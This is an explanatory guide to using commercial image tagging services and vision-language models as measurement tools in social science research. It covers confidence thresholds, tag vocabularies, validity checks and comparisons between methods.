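# Automatic image tagging services as research instruments: accuracy, bias and how to validate the tags

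## How a tagging service labels a photograph

An image tagging service is a commercial system that receives a photograph over the internet and returns a list of words describing what it shows. These words are *tags*, which the providers often call labels. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each sell a tagging service as part of their cloud-computing businesses, and smaller firms such as Clarifai and Imagga specialise in tagging. Most customers want to search collections of pictures too large to sort by hand. Imagga's *AI-Powered Image Tagging API* lists among its users the photo site Unsplash, which wanted better image search, and a software company that tags more than 2.5 million images a month.

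Researchers also have too many images to label easily by hand. In *Images as Data for Social Science Research*, Webb Williams, Casas and Wilkerson cite a count of 869 Instagram uploads a second on one day in September 2018. For their own study of the Black Lives Matter movement, they needed several kinds of label for about 9,500 images from Twitter. Human coders are slow and expensive, while a tagging service is quick. A few wrong tags do little harm on a photo site, but in a study of how often politicians post pictures of women, the tags are the data, so wrong tags directly affect the result.

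Google Cloud uses a photograph of a street scene as the worked example in its instructions for developers. The file is named after Setagaya, a ward of Tokyo. Google's service returns five tags for the photograph: "street", "snapshot", "town", "night" and "alley".

### Sending the picture

The researcher's program sends a request containing the picture, the name of the analysis wanted and, optionally, a maximum number of results. The picture can be either the file itself, encoded as text, or a link to a copy online. The Setagaya request includes no caption, date or account name, so the tags have to come from the picture alone.

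The size of a photograph and of the objects in it matters for tagging. *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, recommends pictures of at least 640 by 480 pixels for its image service, Rekognition, though the service accepts anything from 80 pixels a side. The smallest object of interest should measure at least 5% of the picture's shorter side, or 45 pixels in a picture of 1600 by 900. A placard at the back of a crowd can easily be smaller than that. Microsoft accepts pictures from just over 50 pixels a side to just under 16,000.

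File format can matter too. According to AWS's *DetectLabels* reference page, Amazon's tagging function turns a JPEG upright if the file records how the camera was held, but it doesn't do this for PNGs. A phone picture converted from JPEG to PNG may therefore reach the model sideways.

### A score for every word

Behind the service sits a neural network with a fixed *vocabulary*, the set of tags it can return. It takes in the pixels and puts out one raw number, $z_w$, for each word $w$. There are two common ways to turn the raw numbers into scores. One makes the words compete:

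$$s_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so all the scores together add up to 1. That suits a question with a single right answer, such as which breed of dog a picture shows. The other way treats each word as its own yes-or-no question:

$$s_w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_w}}$$

Here "street" and "night" can both come close to 1, which a tagging service needs because a photograph shows many things at once.

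The companies do not publish their formulas, but their sample results rule out a method in which all the words compete for shares of a total score of 1. The five Setagaya scores run from 0.873 for "street" to 0.713 for "alley" and add up to 4.09. In Microsoft's *Image tagging (version 4.0)*, a picture of a house and garden gets 23 tags with scores between 0.854 and 0.996, which add up to more than 21.

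Although the service scores each tag separately, the tags are not independent evidence, because all the scores come from the same processing of the same pixels. Scores for related words therefore tend to rise together. Microsoft's house is also tagged "home", "property" and "real estate", each at 0.97 or above. In an example from AWS, a flower gets the tags "tulip", "flower" and "plant", all at exactly 99.0562. The most likely explanation is that Amazon's system scores the specific word and copies the number to the broader ones, in which case the three scores are only one piece of evidence.

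The number attached to a tag is its *confidence score*, which AWS defines as the probability, from 0 to 100, that the prediction is correct. If a beach photograph scores 99 for "water" and 35 for "palm tree", it probably contains water and probably no palm tree. Google and Microsoft use a scale from 0 to 1. Even if 80 of every 100 tags with a score of 80 are right for the provider's test pictures, the share may be different for a collection of campaign posters.

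Google also returns a second number, "topicality", for how relevant a tag is to the picture as a whole. Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse* gives the example that "tower" is more relevant to a picture of the Eiffel Tower than to one with a distant tall building, even if the model is equally sure that there is a tower in both. In the Setagaya example, the two numbers are identical for every tag. Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* announced in August 2024 that with a new model the field "is now populated correctly", so topicality values from before that date are best not used.

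### The threshold and the cap

A full list would have thousands of words per photograph, most with confidence scores near zero, so the service shortens it with a *threshold*, a *cap* or both. A threshold drops every tag whose score falls below a chosen value. A cap limits the number of tags and keeps those with the highest scores.

The default settings differ between services. Google returns at most 10 tags unless the user asks for another number. Amazon's default limit is 1,000, which few photographs are likely to reach, so the confidence threshold usually determines how many tags are returned. Amazon's technical reference gives the default threshold as 55, but its FAQs give it as 50. The user can set the threshold anywhere from 0 to 100, which is safer than relying on a default that is documented inconsistently. AWS advises that the best value depends on the application and is often higher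 than the default.

For research, it is safest to set the threshold as low and the cap as high as the service allows, store all the results, and filter them afterwards. Researchers can raise the threshold later using the stored scores, but to lower it they would have to pay to tag the whole collection again, perhaps with a newer model under the same name.

The service returns a structured text file with an entry for each tag. Google's entries contain the word (always in English), the scores and an identifier that links the word to Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of things and concepts. The identifier for "street" is /m/01c8br. Amazon adds broader words, alternative names and the version number of the model. The version number is the only part of the response that shows whether two batches of pictures went through the same model.

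### Boxes, captions and faces

The same companies sell several other kinds of image analysis, often through the same request, and papers do not always keep them apart.

A tag such as "person" applies to the whole picture and doesn't indicate how many people are in it or where they are. A researcher who needs that information has to use object detection, which draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each thing it finds. Webb Williams and colleagues suggest using the boxes to count people or to check whether a flag is in the middle of the frame. Google returns tags and boxes in separate lists. Amazon's tagging function includes boxes with the tags for common objects, such as cars and people, but not with other tags.

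Microsoft's service bases its captions, which are whole sentences, on the tags, according to *Image tagging*. The caption is therefore not an independent description of the picture, and its agreement with the tags is weak evidence that either is right.

Face analysis is a separate product that finds faces and estimates attributes of each one. Amazon's version estimates gender and whether the person is smiling or wearing sunglasses, while Google's estimates the likelihood of joy, sorrow, anger, surprise and headwear. A study of women in politicians' photographs could use the tag "woman", if the service offers it, or the gender estimate from face analysis. These are different measurements with different errors, and the second needs a visible face. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what its service offers. The feature overview lists gender and age among the results of face detection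 in the older version 3.2, but in its transparency note, Microsoft denies that Image Analysis predicts facial attributes and warns customers not to use it to classify age or gender.

### Where the words come from

A model can only return words that somebody has attached to pictures. In the classic method, people label a set of images, and developers train the network on them, adjusting it until its output matches the labels. They then test it on labelled images they held back from training.

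Treccani's *How machines see the world* describes how companies obtain such labels. They hire workers through crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, at a few cents per image, to answer questions like whether a picture contains a cat, or to draw a box around a dog. Workers who choose their own words produce a mess of synonyms, plurals and different languages, so some platforms give them a fixed list of terms. To catch bad work, the organisers mix in pictures with known answers, ask workers to check one another, or collect many answers per picture and compare them. Comparing answers is the most popular method, but it only removes the quirks of individual workers, not habits that most of them share.

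Some annotators' habits are surprisingly specific. Treccani quotes Adela Barriuso, who labelled more than 250,000 objects and wrote about doing it. Barriuso usually skipped pictures that looked hard to label, such as a laboratory full of tables with no obvious name. Barriuso also had a rule never to label things behind glass, and so labelled a cake in a transparent box as a container, where another annotator would have written "cake". Commercial tags must also depend on rules of this sort, such as whether a politician behind a car window counts as a person, but nobody outside the companies knows what those rules are.

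The newer method trains a model on pictures and the text that already accompanies them. Microsoft trained Florence, the model behind much of version 4.0, on billions of image-text pairs. Collections that large usually come from the web, where captions and surrounding text replace paid labels. ImageNet, the best-known collection of the older kind, has just over 14 million images. The web collections are far more varied, but people who write captions seldom mention what everyone can see, so a wedding picture appears far more often with the word "wedding" than with the word "chair".

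Tag vocabularies are often hierarchical. Many are modeled on WordNet, a Princeton University database that groups English synonyms and files each group under a broader one, so "beagle" falls under "hound" and, further up, "dog". ImageNet took its categories from WordNet's nouns. Amazon's tags have a similar hierarchy, so a photograph tagged "car" is also tagged "vehicle" and "transportation". Microsoft's tags have no hierarchy, so a photograph can be tagged "deer" but not "animal". (An older Microsoft feature does sort pictures into a hierarchy, but according to Microsoft's *Image categorization* it has only 86 categories, compared with thousands of tags.) To count animal pictures, a researcher would therefore need one tag from Amazon but a long list of species from Microsoft.

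Synonyms cause a smaller version of the same problem. In a football picture from Firebase's *Image Labeling*, a guide to Google's service for app developers, "football player" scores 0.951 and "soccer player" 0.903, so a threshold of 0.92 would keep the first tag and drop the second. Amazon handles this by storing alternative names, called aliases, under a main tag. These can be loose matches. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Labels adds 600 new labels, including landmarks* lists "dawn" as an alias of "sunset" and "wallaby" as an alias of "kangaroo".

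### What the providers do not publish

Amazon's customers can check whether its tagging service has a tag for "picket line". In July 2021, AWS gave them access to its complete list of tags, which they can download or search (AWS, 2021).

The other large services give a number and some examples. Google's has recognised more than 10,000 entities since June 2017, and the published samples range from "potato chip" to "government". Google does list every tag of a much smaller model that it supplies for phone apps, but those tags, a little over 400, are not the vocabulary of the cloud service. Imagga advertises more than 3,000 tags, and Microsoft says it has "thousands". In January 2025 a developer asked for the full list on Microsoft's help forum, having noticed that "car" sometimes arrived without "vehicle" (Zeemage Support, 2025, *VisualFeatures.Tags tag hierarcy & list of tags*). The moderator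 confirmed that tags have no hierarchy and suggested that the developer map narrow tags to broad ones, but did not supply a list of tags.

The companies disclose even less about their training pictures. Amazon mentions "massive amounts" of labelled data, and Microsoft mentions billions of pairs. Outsiders can't tell from this which kinds of people, places or objects are too rare in the training data, and can only find out by testing the tags on pictures whose content is known.

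### What a missing tag means

Suppose a researcher is counting bicycles in street scenes and the Setagaya response has no "bicycle" tag. Recording a zero could be wrong, because the tag may be missing for at least four reasons.

1. The model gave "bicycle" a score close to zero. This is the only case in which the missing tag is evidence that there is no bicycle, and even then the bicycle may have been too small or half hidden.
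2. The model gave it a middling score, and the threshold removed it.
3. The vocabulary has no such word, or has it under another name.
4. Other words had higher scores and filled the list. Google's ready-made request for this very picture sets the cap at five, and the printed response has exactly five tags. Whatever came sixth is lost.

The third cause is the most damaging because it affects every picture at once. On February 19, 2020, Google Cloud replaced the tags "man" and "woman" with neutral words such as "person", reasoning that a person's gender cannot be inferred from appearance. A project that tagged politicians' pictures every month, before and after that date, and took a missing "woman" tag to mean that no woman was pictured would have found no women from that day on. Amazon made a less noticeable change when it turned some tags into aliases. "Cell phone" was once in the main list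 but now appears only as another name for "mobile phone", so a program that searches the main list for "cell phone" finds nothing. Amazon's filters, which restrict a response to chosen tags, do not accept aliases either.

A researcher can tell some of these causes apart. Running the photograph again with the lowest threshold and the highest cap recovers tags that either setting had removed. To check whether a word is missing from the vocabulary, a researcher can look it up in Amazon's list. For the other services, the best available test is to submit a few dozen pictures that plainly show, for example, a bicycle. If the tag never appears, the word is probably missing from the vocabulary, and the researcher should record it as "not measured". Researchers should run this test in the same weeks as the tagging, because vocabularies change with model updates and whole services close (Microsoft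 will shut down Image Analysis on September 25, 2028).

### Words for right and wrong tags

Suppose four of ten photographs show a dog. A service gives the tag "dog" to five of the ten: three of the dog pictures and two pictures of cats.

| | Tagged "dog" | Not tagged "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a dog | 3 | 1 |
| Shows no dog | 2 | 4 |

*Precision* is the share of tagged pictures that show the thing, here 3 out of 5, or 60%. *Recall* is the share of pictures showing the thing that were tagged, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of pictures without the thing that were tagged anyway, here 2 out of 6, or 33%. People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of tags that are wrong, which is 2 out of 5, or 40%.

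Changing the threshold changes all of these measures. If a higher threshold removes the tag from one dog and one cat, precision rises to 2 out of 3 and the false-positive rate falls to 1 out of 6, but recall drops to 2 out of 4. Microsoft describes the same trade-off and recommends high precision for photo search and high recall for insurance claims, where a human reviewer can discard the mistakes. A study that counts photographs should use the definitions above, because Microsoft's concern objects within one image. Microsoft's definition of recall also counts detected objects "without regard to their correctness", which is not the usual meaning.

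A nearly correct total doesn't prove that the tags are correct. The service found five dog pictures when there were four, so its total was off by only one, although it got three pictures wrong. The dog it missed partly offset the two cats it tagged as dogs.

A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same answer, and *valid* if the answer is about the concept the researcher had in mind. A service that returns "town" for the Setagaya street every time is reliable, but its tag would be a bad measure of how poor or crowded the neighbourhood is. Occupation tags in Google's vocabulary, such as "actor", "florist" and "police", raise the same problem with validity. A photograph can show an apron and a counter full of tulips, but not whether the person behind the counter is a florist, a customer or a politician on a campaign visit.

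## Turning a research concept into tags

Tags name things such as aprons and tulips, while researchers usually want to measure something more abstract. In *Automated Visual Content Analysis (AVCA) in Communication Research*, Araujo, Lock and van de Velde (2020) studied images from the websites of Europe's most profitable companies to measure how often they showed each side of sustainability (people, planet and profit). One insurer's picture shows two women drinking coffee by a large window, with office towers outside. A tagging service returned "coffee", "daylight", "photograph", "red", "window" and "woman", but a researcher can't tell from any of these tags whether the picture is about people or profit.

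Social scientists call the concept they want to measure a *construct*. To measure a construct with tags, a researcher needs a definition of it, a list of tags that count for or against it, and a rule for combining them.

### Defining a nature photograph

In *Pan-Arctic analysis of cultural ecosystem services using social media*, Runge, Hausner and colleagues (2020) wanted to use 805,684 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr to map the non-material benefits that people get from nature in the Arctic. Because a photograph doesn't show a benefit, they asked the narrower question of which parts of nature each picture shows. They separated biotic nature (plants, animals and other living things) from abiotic nature, such as rock, water and snow. They counted people as non-nature and put domestic animals in a separate category for pets.

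It is best to decide such edge cases before looking at any tags, because the definition otherwise tends to drift towards the tags the service offers. Even this definition leaves some cases undecided. For example, many reindeer in northern Norway belong to herders, so a coder could call them wildlife or domestic animals.

Written rules can get very detailed. For *Beyond Algorithms*, Acuña-Pardo, Revilla and Padilla asked people in Spain for photographs of their home workstations and coded more than 60 variables from them by hand. Only objects inside the room counted, so a tree outside the window did not. An open laptop counted as a keyboard, a touchpad and a camera, even if they weren't visible. For the type of table, coders wrote "not applicable" if they could see no table and "don't know" if they could see too little of it to tell. A list of tags can't make that last distinction, because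 the tag for the type of table is missing in both cases.

### Sorting the tags

Google's service returned 6,660 different tags for the Arctic photographs in the spring of 2018. Runge and colleagues kept up to 20 tags per photograph with scores of at least 0.6, and manually sorted the 5,056 tags that appeared on four or more photographs. Starting from tags the service has returned is much safer than guessing, because few people would have thought of "fell", "loch" or "ecoregion", which were all common.

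A few of these decisions affect a large share of the photographs. "Sky", on 56% of them, went under non-nature, and "landscape", on 17%, went under biotic nature. A picture of bare rock under a sky could therefore count as living nature because of the tag "landscape" and as non-nature because of the tag "sky". Overall, 53.2% of the photographs counted as biotic nature, 62.9% as abiotic nature and 93.1% as non-nature. A single tag was enough to put a photograph in a category, and most photographs were in several, so the last figure does not mean that only 7% of the pictures were of nature.

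Researchers can easily test a doubtful decision about a tag by recomputing the result without it. If the share of biotic photographs stays near 53% when "landscape" is left out, the decision matters little, but if the share drops to 45%, the researcher has to defend it.

Some tags also don't mean what they seem to. In the sustainability study, one author sorted the tags into the three themes and then looked at ten random pictures for each tag. "Field" could be farmland, a lawn or a football pitch, and "race" could be ethnicity or a car race. "Vertebrate" seemed to fit the planet theme, but most of the pictures showed people, so the author dropped it. "Luxury" turned up on offices and meeting rooms instead of luxury goods. The author kept it as a sign of profit, which is reasonable as long as nobody later uses it to count luxury goods.

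### Rules for combining tags

Suppose a researcher wants photographs of living nature outdoors. The tags "herd", "tree", "grass", "plant", "flower" and "tulip" count in a photograph's favor, and "desk", "room" and "table" count against it. The example below applies three simple rules to five invented photographs.

| Photograph | Tags | Any nature tag | At least two nature tags | Any nature tag, no indoor tag | Fits the definition |
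|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reindeer on snow | herd, snow, sky | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Birch forest | tree, grass, plant | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Office with a pot plant | plant, desk, room | yes | no | no | no |
| Vase of tulips | tulip, flower, plant, table | yes | yes | no | no |
| Distant seabird | sea, sky, horizon | no | no | no | yes |

Counting tags fails on the vase, even though it seems stricter than accepting any tag, because "tulip", "flower" and "plant" are one piece of evidence. The rule that uses indoor tags does best here, although it misses the seabird, as every rule does, and would wrongly exclude a photo of a picnic table in a meadow.

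Runge and colleagues accepted any tag on the list. That rule finds the most true cases, but the errors add up. If each of $k$ tags has a false-positive rate of $f$ and the errors are independent, the chance that a photograph without the thing gets at least one of the tags is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

With 50 tags, each wrongly applied to 0.5% of pictures, about 22% of pictures would get at least one wrong tag if the errors were independent. Real errors tend to fall on the same pictures, so the actual share is smaller, but a long list of tags still needs more checking than a short one.

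False positives add up when a researcher uses tags to classify people rather than photographs. In the Arctic data, 7.4% of photographs showed wildlife, but 41.0% of users had taken at least one such photograph. Users averaged 59 photographs each. With a false-positive rate of 1%, someone with 59 photographs and no wildlife in any of them would have a 45% chance of being counted as a wildlife photographer. Requiring two or three wildlife photographs per person would make the share of users much less sensitive to tagging errors.

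### Learning the weights from coded pictures

Instead of writing the rule, a researcher can have people code a few hundred pictures and train a small model to predict their codes from the tags. In the linear version, a picture belongs to the category if

$$b_0+\sum_w b_w x_w>0$$

Here $x_w$ is 1 if the picture has tag $w$ and 0 if it doesn't, or it can be the tag's confidence score. Training sets the weights $b_w$, and tags that count against the construct get negative weights. The any-tag rule is the special case in which every listed tag has a weight of 1, all others have 0, and $b_0$ is −0.5.

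Araujo and colleagues compared this method with their expert's list, which had 51 tags for people, 16 for planet and 24 for profit. They trained the models on 781 hand-coded images, using tags from Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. The trained models generally did better than the expert's list, which matched the other methods on only one of the three themes. On 192 new images, the best models had F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.81 for people, 0.81 for planet and 0.63 for profit.

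The low score for profit probably has more to do with the construct than with the tags. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the two human coders scored 0.82 for people and 0.78 for planet but only 0.58 for profit. If two people with the same codebook can't agree on which pictures show profit, a model trained on their codes has few consistent examples to learn from.

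Another problem is that the planet and profit models used only the 2,905 tags that had appeared in training, although the full collection of 21,841 images had 8,292. The results also look odd compared with the hand coding, in which people appeared in 59% of the training images and profit in 55%. In the full collection, the models found people in 37% and profit in 56%. Some of this gap may come from sampling, because the hand-coded set had roughly equal numbers of images from each company. But if the models missed many pictures of people, the study's main finding, that profit comes first and people second, could be the result of tagging errors.

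Researchers without a fixed construct can group the tags with a topic model, which treats each picture's tags as a short text and looks for words that tend to occur together. Araujo and colleagues got three topics this way, and two team members independently matched them to people, planet and profit. They already had those themes in mind, though, and the "profit" topic consisted of tags like "font", "illustration", "text" and "symbol", which looks more like a group of logos and graphics. Araujo and colleagues advise caution, and grouping is best kept for exploring a collection before writing the definition.

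### Reading a sample of pictures

Looking at ten pictures per tag is a good way to catch misleading tags, but it can't reveal pictures the rule missed, because every picture checked has the tag. To find those, such as the seabird, the researcher also has to look at pictures the rule rejected.

Runge and colleagues drew about 300 random photographs from each of ten regions, regardless of their tags. Four people coded 2,645 of them using the same categories that the researchers had used for the tags. This kind of sample shows both which photographs were wrongly put in a category and which were wrongly left out. Drawing equal numbers from each region also keeps Iceland, where most of the nature photographs were taken, from outweighing Greenland. But the sample doesn't test the categories themselves, because the coders could confirm that a picture contained a tree but not that the photographer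 had benefited from it.

If the sample reveals a mistake, the researcher may need to change the tag list, the rule for combining tags or the definition of the concept. The researcher should then check the new version on pictures that weren't used to revise it. Otherwise, the revision may fit only the quirks of the first sample.

### What a photograph cannot settle

If two people disagree about whether someone in a picture is wearing a hat, a sharper picture will usually settle it. But occupation, mood and attractiveness are inferences from what is visible, and often nothing in the picture could settle a disagreement about them.

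If 100 photographs of people in aprons behind flower counters are alike in every way that matters, any method that uses only the picture has to give them all the same answer. If 70 of those people are florists, its best answer is "florist", which is wrong in 30 cases. A better model or a more careful coder can't improve on that. A sharper photograph helps only if it adds evidence, such as a readable name badge.

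The missing evidence has to come from another source. For occupation, this could be a staff list. For mood, the researcher could ask the person, since Peng, Lock and Salah (2023) point out in *Automated Visual Analysis for the Study of Social Media Effects* that it is doubtful that facial expressions accurately reflect inner emotions. Even "smile" is ambiguous as a tag. Attractiveness has no such record because it depends on who is looking, so the best a researcher can do is choose a group of viewers and report the ratings as that group's.

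Webb Williams and colleagues similarly distinguish the emotion that people in a picture express from the emotion the picture evokes in viewers. A photograph of Donald Trump evokes very different feelings in supporters of different parties, so an average over all viewers may match almost no one's reaction.

Gender and race are harder still, because people disagree about what the categories mean. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, recommend using people's descriptions of themselves, and warn that inferring such attributes is likely to cause harm even when researchers validate carefully. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A Sociotechnical Lens for Evaluating Computer Vision Models*, compared models' detection of gender and emotion with the codes of trained researchers. A model that matches those codes draws the same inferences as the researchers, but the people in the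 pictures might describe themselves differently.

Researchers can often avoid this problem by changing the construct. For example, those studying how politicians present themselves only need to measure whether a senator looks happy to voters, not whether the senator is happy. Peng and colleagues suggest using tags in this way. The tags "baby", "toddler" and "dog" may indicate that politicians are showing their private lives to build closeness with followers, while "flag" and "crowd" may convey professionalism. These interpretations are still guesses. A politician pictured with a dog may be visiting a police kennel, so the researcher has to check how many of the "dog" pictures look personal.

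When no single tag closely matches the construct, researchers can combine several kinds of analysis. For pictures that promote fitness, Peng and colleagues propose combining tags for food and gyms, face and body-pose detection, and any text in the picture. A large body with no detected face might be a sign of sexual objectification, but the software might also have missed the face, so they would train the combined measure on hand-coded pictures.

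### Seven kinds of validity

Jacobs and Wallach list seven kinds of evidence that a measurement measures the intended construct. They treat validity as a matter of degree, so a measure can do well on some kinds of evidence and badly on others. The table shows how each kind applies to a variable for nature photographs.

| Kind of validity | What it asks | A check on the nature variable |
|---|---|---|
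| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Do national parks score higher than car parks? |
| Content | Does the measure cover the construct and nothing else? | Does the list include fungi and insects, and exclude pot plants? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with a measure that researchers have already validated? | Does it match careful human coding? |
| Discriminant | Is it picking up some other construct? | Does it mostly track good weather, or how much people post? |
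| Predictive | Does it go with related things that are not part of the measure? | Do areas with more nature photographs have more visits by hikers? |
| Hypothesis | Does it support substantive hypotheses about the construct? | Do keen wildlife photographers go further from roads? |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the measurements? | Would a park lose funding because its visitors don't use Flickr? |

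Content validity requires the researcher to state which understanding of a disputed construct the study uses, choose the right tags, and combine them with a rule that matches how they relate to the construct. A rule can fail even when its list of tags is perfect, as the vase of tulips example showed.

Jacobs and Wallach warn that convergent validity, or agreement with other measures of the same concept, gives a false sense of security when those measures are poorly validated. If two tagging services both label any green background as nature, their tags will match even when both are wrong.

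One example of a hidden mismatch comes from American health care. Some models select patients for extra care by predicting their future costs, on the assumption that people who need more care cost more. But Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with the same needs, because they had less access to care. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

Photographs can have the same problem, because posting a picture also depends on access and habit. Runge and colleagues left out users with only one or two pictures in the region, reasoning that they were just trying out Flickr. Those users posted less than 1% of the photographs but made up about 36% of the users. Some of them may have been ordinary visitors who enjoyed the scenery and seldom post anything. The study does better on the hypothesis row of the table, because it found that people who take more pictures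 of wildlife do travel further from roads.

### How much published studies check

Tagging is attractive because it is fast. In *Answering Mobile Surveys With Images*, Bosch, Revilla and Paura (2019) asked 1,614 young adults in Spain and Mexico to upload photographs as part of a survey. Google's service coded 1,818 images in under five minutes, while a human coder needed nearly 35 hours, or about an hour for every 52 images. More detailed work is slower, and the coders of the home workstations managed only about 12 images an hour. The five minutes don't include the work of defining categories and reading samples.

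Bosch and colleagues found that the service and the coder gave similar codes to 52.4% of the photographs that people took during the survey and to 65.0% of those already on their phones. Because there was only one coder, we can't tell how many of the differences were the coder's mistakes or reasonable differences in wording. According to Araujo and colleagues, further analyses in the study led to similar conclusions with either set of codes, which is reassuring, but only for those conclusions.

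Comparisons between countries need extra checking. *Understanding climate-related visual storytelling on TikTok* (Zeng and Yan, 2024) used computer vision and topic modelling to compare 7,564 climate videos from Indonesia, Japan, Pakistan, the Philippines, Thailand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It found that political and cultural context shaped the videos' storytelling. The abstract doesn't mention any comparison with human coding. If the software recognises British objects better than Pakistani ones, some of the difference between the countries' videos will come from the software, so each country needs a hand-coded sample. With video, researchers also have to choose whether to count frames or whole videos. If one frame with a tree is enough for a video to count as showing trees, longer videos are more likely to be counted.

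Some studies don't define their concept clearly enough for anyone to check it. *Digital windows into nature's values* (Ghermandi, Calcagni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 218 studies that used social media to measure the benefits of nature. Seventeen used Google's tagging service, seven used Clarifai and four used Microsoft's. The 117 studies that sorted posts into categories together used 476 different category names, and in 16% of cases the criteria for identifying a particular benefit were unclear. "Cultural heritage" could mean a religious building in one study and a restaurant meal in another.

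Recreation is easier to recognise, but Ghermandi and colleagues found that studies often didn't examine what nature contributed to it. A "cycling" tag on a forest picture is good evidence of cycling, but it doesn't show whether the cyclist came for the forest or was riding to work.

To measure beauty, some studies relied on the researchers' own opinion of which landscapes were attractive. Ghermandi and colleagues consider it more rigorous to look for words such as "beauty" or "stunning" in what users wrote, because those are the users' own judgements. A study based on tags could do this by analysing the captions separately. It would then capture only the judgements of people who write captions, and would have to check whether they photograph the same places as everyone else.

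## Choosing between a tagging service and a vision-language model

Runge and colleagues had to sort more than 5,000 tags by hand because Google's vocabulary wasn't made for studying Arctic nature. A *vision-language model*, a general AI model that takes in pictures and text, removes that step. The researcher defines the categories in an instruction, called a prompt, and the model returns one for each picture.

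A third option is to train a classifier on the study's own pictures. People label some of them, often a few thousand, and a smaller model learns to reproduce the labels from the pixels. Unlike the models that Araujo and colleagues trained on tags, this classifier doesn't depend on a company's vocabulary.

| | Tagging service | Vision-language model with a codebook | Classifier trained on the study's images |
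|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the construct | Limited to what the available tags can express | Any category the researcher can define in words | Any category people can label consistently, even if it is hard to define |
| Cost | A fee per image, but stored tags can serve later questions | A fee or computing time per image, again for each new question | Many hours of labelling, then little per image |
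| Privacy | Images go to the provider | Images go to the provider unless the model runs locally | Images can stay on the researcher's computer |
| Repeatability | The provider can change the model or vocabulary | Good with a saved copy of the model, otherwise up to the provider | Good, because the researcher keeps the model |
| Skill | A short program, plus rules for combining tags | A short program and a tested prompt, more to run it locally | Machine-learning skills and suitable hardware |

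Privacy and repeatability depend mostly on who runs the model. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, so a researcher can run one locally and keep a copy that never changes. Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026), in *What Does the Model See?*, ran six such models on a single graphics card, although it was a data-centre card with 80 GB of memory. Switching from a tagging service to a commercial vision-language model doesn't solve the repeatability problem. Microsoft lists GPT models among the replacements for the tagging service it is closing in 2028, but companies retire those models too.

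Costs depend on the number of questions and the number of pictures. Coding 1.2 million pictures on five dimensions, with a separate prompt for each dimension, takes about six million requests. For a trained classifier, labelling is the main expense. Bosch and colleagues' coder managed 52 images an hour, and at that rate 4,700 pictures would take about 90 hours.

### Two direct comparisons

*Seeing Candidates at Scale* (Achmann-Denkler, Haim and Wolff, 2026) compared three ways of counting people in Instagram pictures of leading candidates from the 2021 German election campaign: Google's object detection, the open-source face detector RetinaFace, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI vision-language model from May 2024. The possible answers were 0, 1, 2, and 3 or more, and the reference was the majority answer of three human coders.

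On 193 pictures from stories, which disappear after 24 hours, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.86, averaged over the four answers, compared with 0.58 for Google's service and 0.48 for RetinaFace. On 145 pictures from permanent posts, GPT-4o scored 0.93, Google's service 0.44 and RetinaFace 0.53.

Google's service and RetinaFace often counted too many people because they included faces in the background or on posters. The prompt for GPT-4o specified people "in the focus of the image", which is much closer to what the study was meant to measure. Google's service did badly here largely because of this difference in which people to count. A study of crowds would need to include the people in the background.

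GPT-4o did better overall than a specialised face-recognition model at checking whether a named candidate was in a picture, but it failed on a few clear portraits, usually with a comment that it could not identify individuals. Researchers should record such refusals separately, because counting them as "candidate not pictured" would bias the results.

*WildFireCan-MMD* (Sherritt, Nejadgholi and Amini, 2025) compares vision-language models with a trained classifier. One of the three researchers sorted 4,688 text-image pairs from posts about Canadian wildfires into 12 themes, such as evacuees, smoke and insurance, plus "other". A classifier trained on 80% of the pairs had an F1 score of 0.83 on the rest. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that received only the category descriptions, scored 0.23 lower.

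That comparison probably overstates the classifier's advantage. The same person labelled the training and test data, so the classifier could learn that person's habits. A post with several pictures also became several pairs with the same text, so some texts may have appeared in both sets. The classifier's lead over a current vision-language model is probably smaller.

### Coding climate pictures from a codebook

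Prasse, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *From Codebooks to VLMs*, ran a much broader test. They collected two sets of pictures from posts about climate change on X (formerly Twitter) between 2019 and 2022. The smaller set has 1,038 pictures, mostly from very popular posts, which experts labelled by hand. The larger set has 1,220,784.

The tests, run in February and March 2026, covered six vision-language models and 15 *CLIP-like* models, named after CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model. A CLIP-like model can't follow instructions. It converts the picture and each category name into lists of numbers, then picks the category whose list is closest to the picture's.

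Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did best on all five of the codebook's dimensions in both sets. The table gives the results for the larger set as macro accuracy, the share of each category's pictures that the model labelled correctly, averaged over the categories.

| Dimension | Some of the categories | Gemini | Best CLIP-like model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | polar bear, pets, no animals | 0.76 | 0.60 |
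| Climate action | protest, politics, sustainable energy | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Consequences | floods, drought, no consequences | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Setting | indoor space, ocean or coast, desert | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Type | photo, meme, infographic | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The score for animals is uncertain because the appendix gives 0.67 instead of 0.76. If the lower figure is correct, animals would no longer be the easiest dimension.

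Gemini's most damaging mistake was labelling pictures as showing climate consequences when they showed none. It applied the "no consequences" label to only 31% of the pictures that belonged in that category. When it used the label, it was right 99% of the time, so researchers can safely use the label to discard irrelevant pictures, but many irrelevant ones will remain.

The larger set has 50,000 pictures, a figure the abstract mistakenly gives as the number of labels that people validated. Three workers checked a label for each of the five dimensions on every picture, for a total of 250,000 labels. They confirmed about 211,000, and Prasse and colleagues scored the models only on those.

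The labels came from an earlier automatic process, in which Gemini models described each picture and another model turned the descriptions into categories. The workers only had to accept or reject these labels. They did not confirm about a third of the labels for setting and 28% of those for type, so those pictures dropped out of the test for that dimension. The test therefore contains only pictures that an automatic method had already labelled acceptably, which probably makes all the scores too high. It may also favour Gemini, although Gemini came first on the expert set too.

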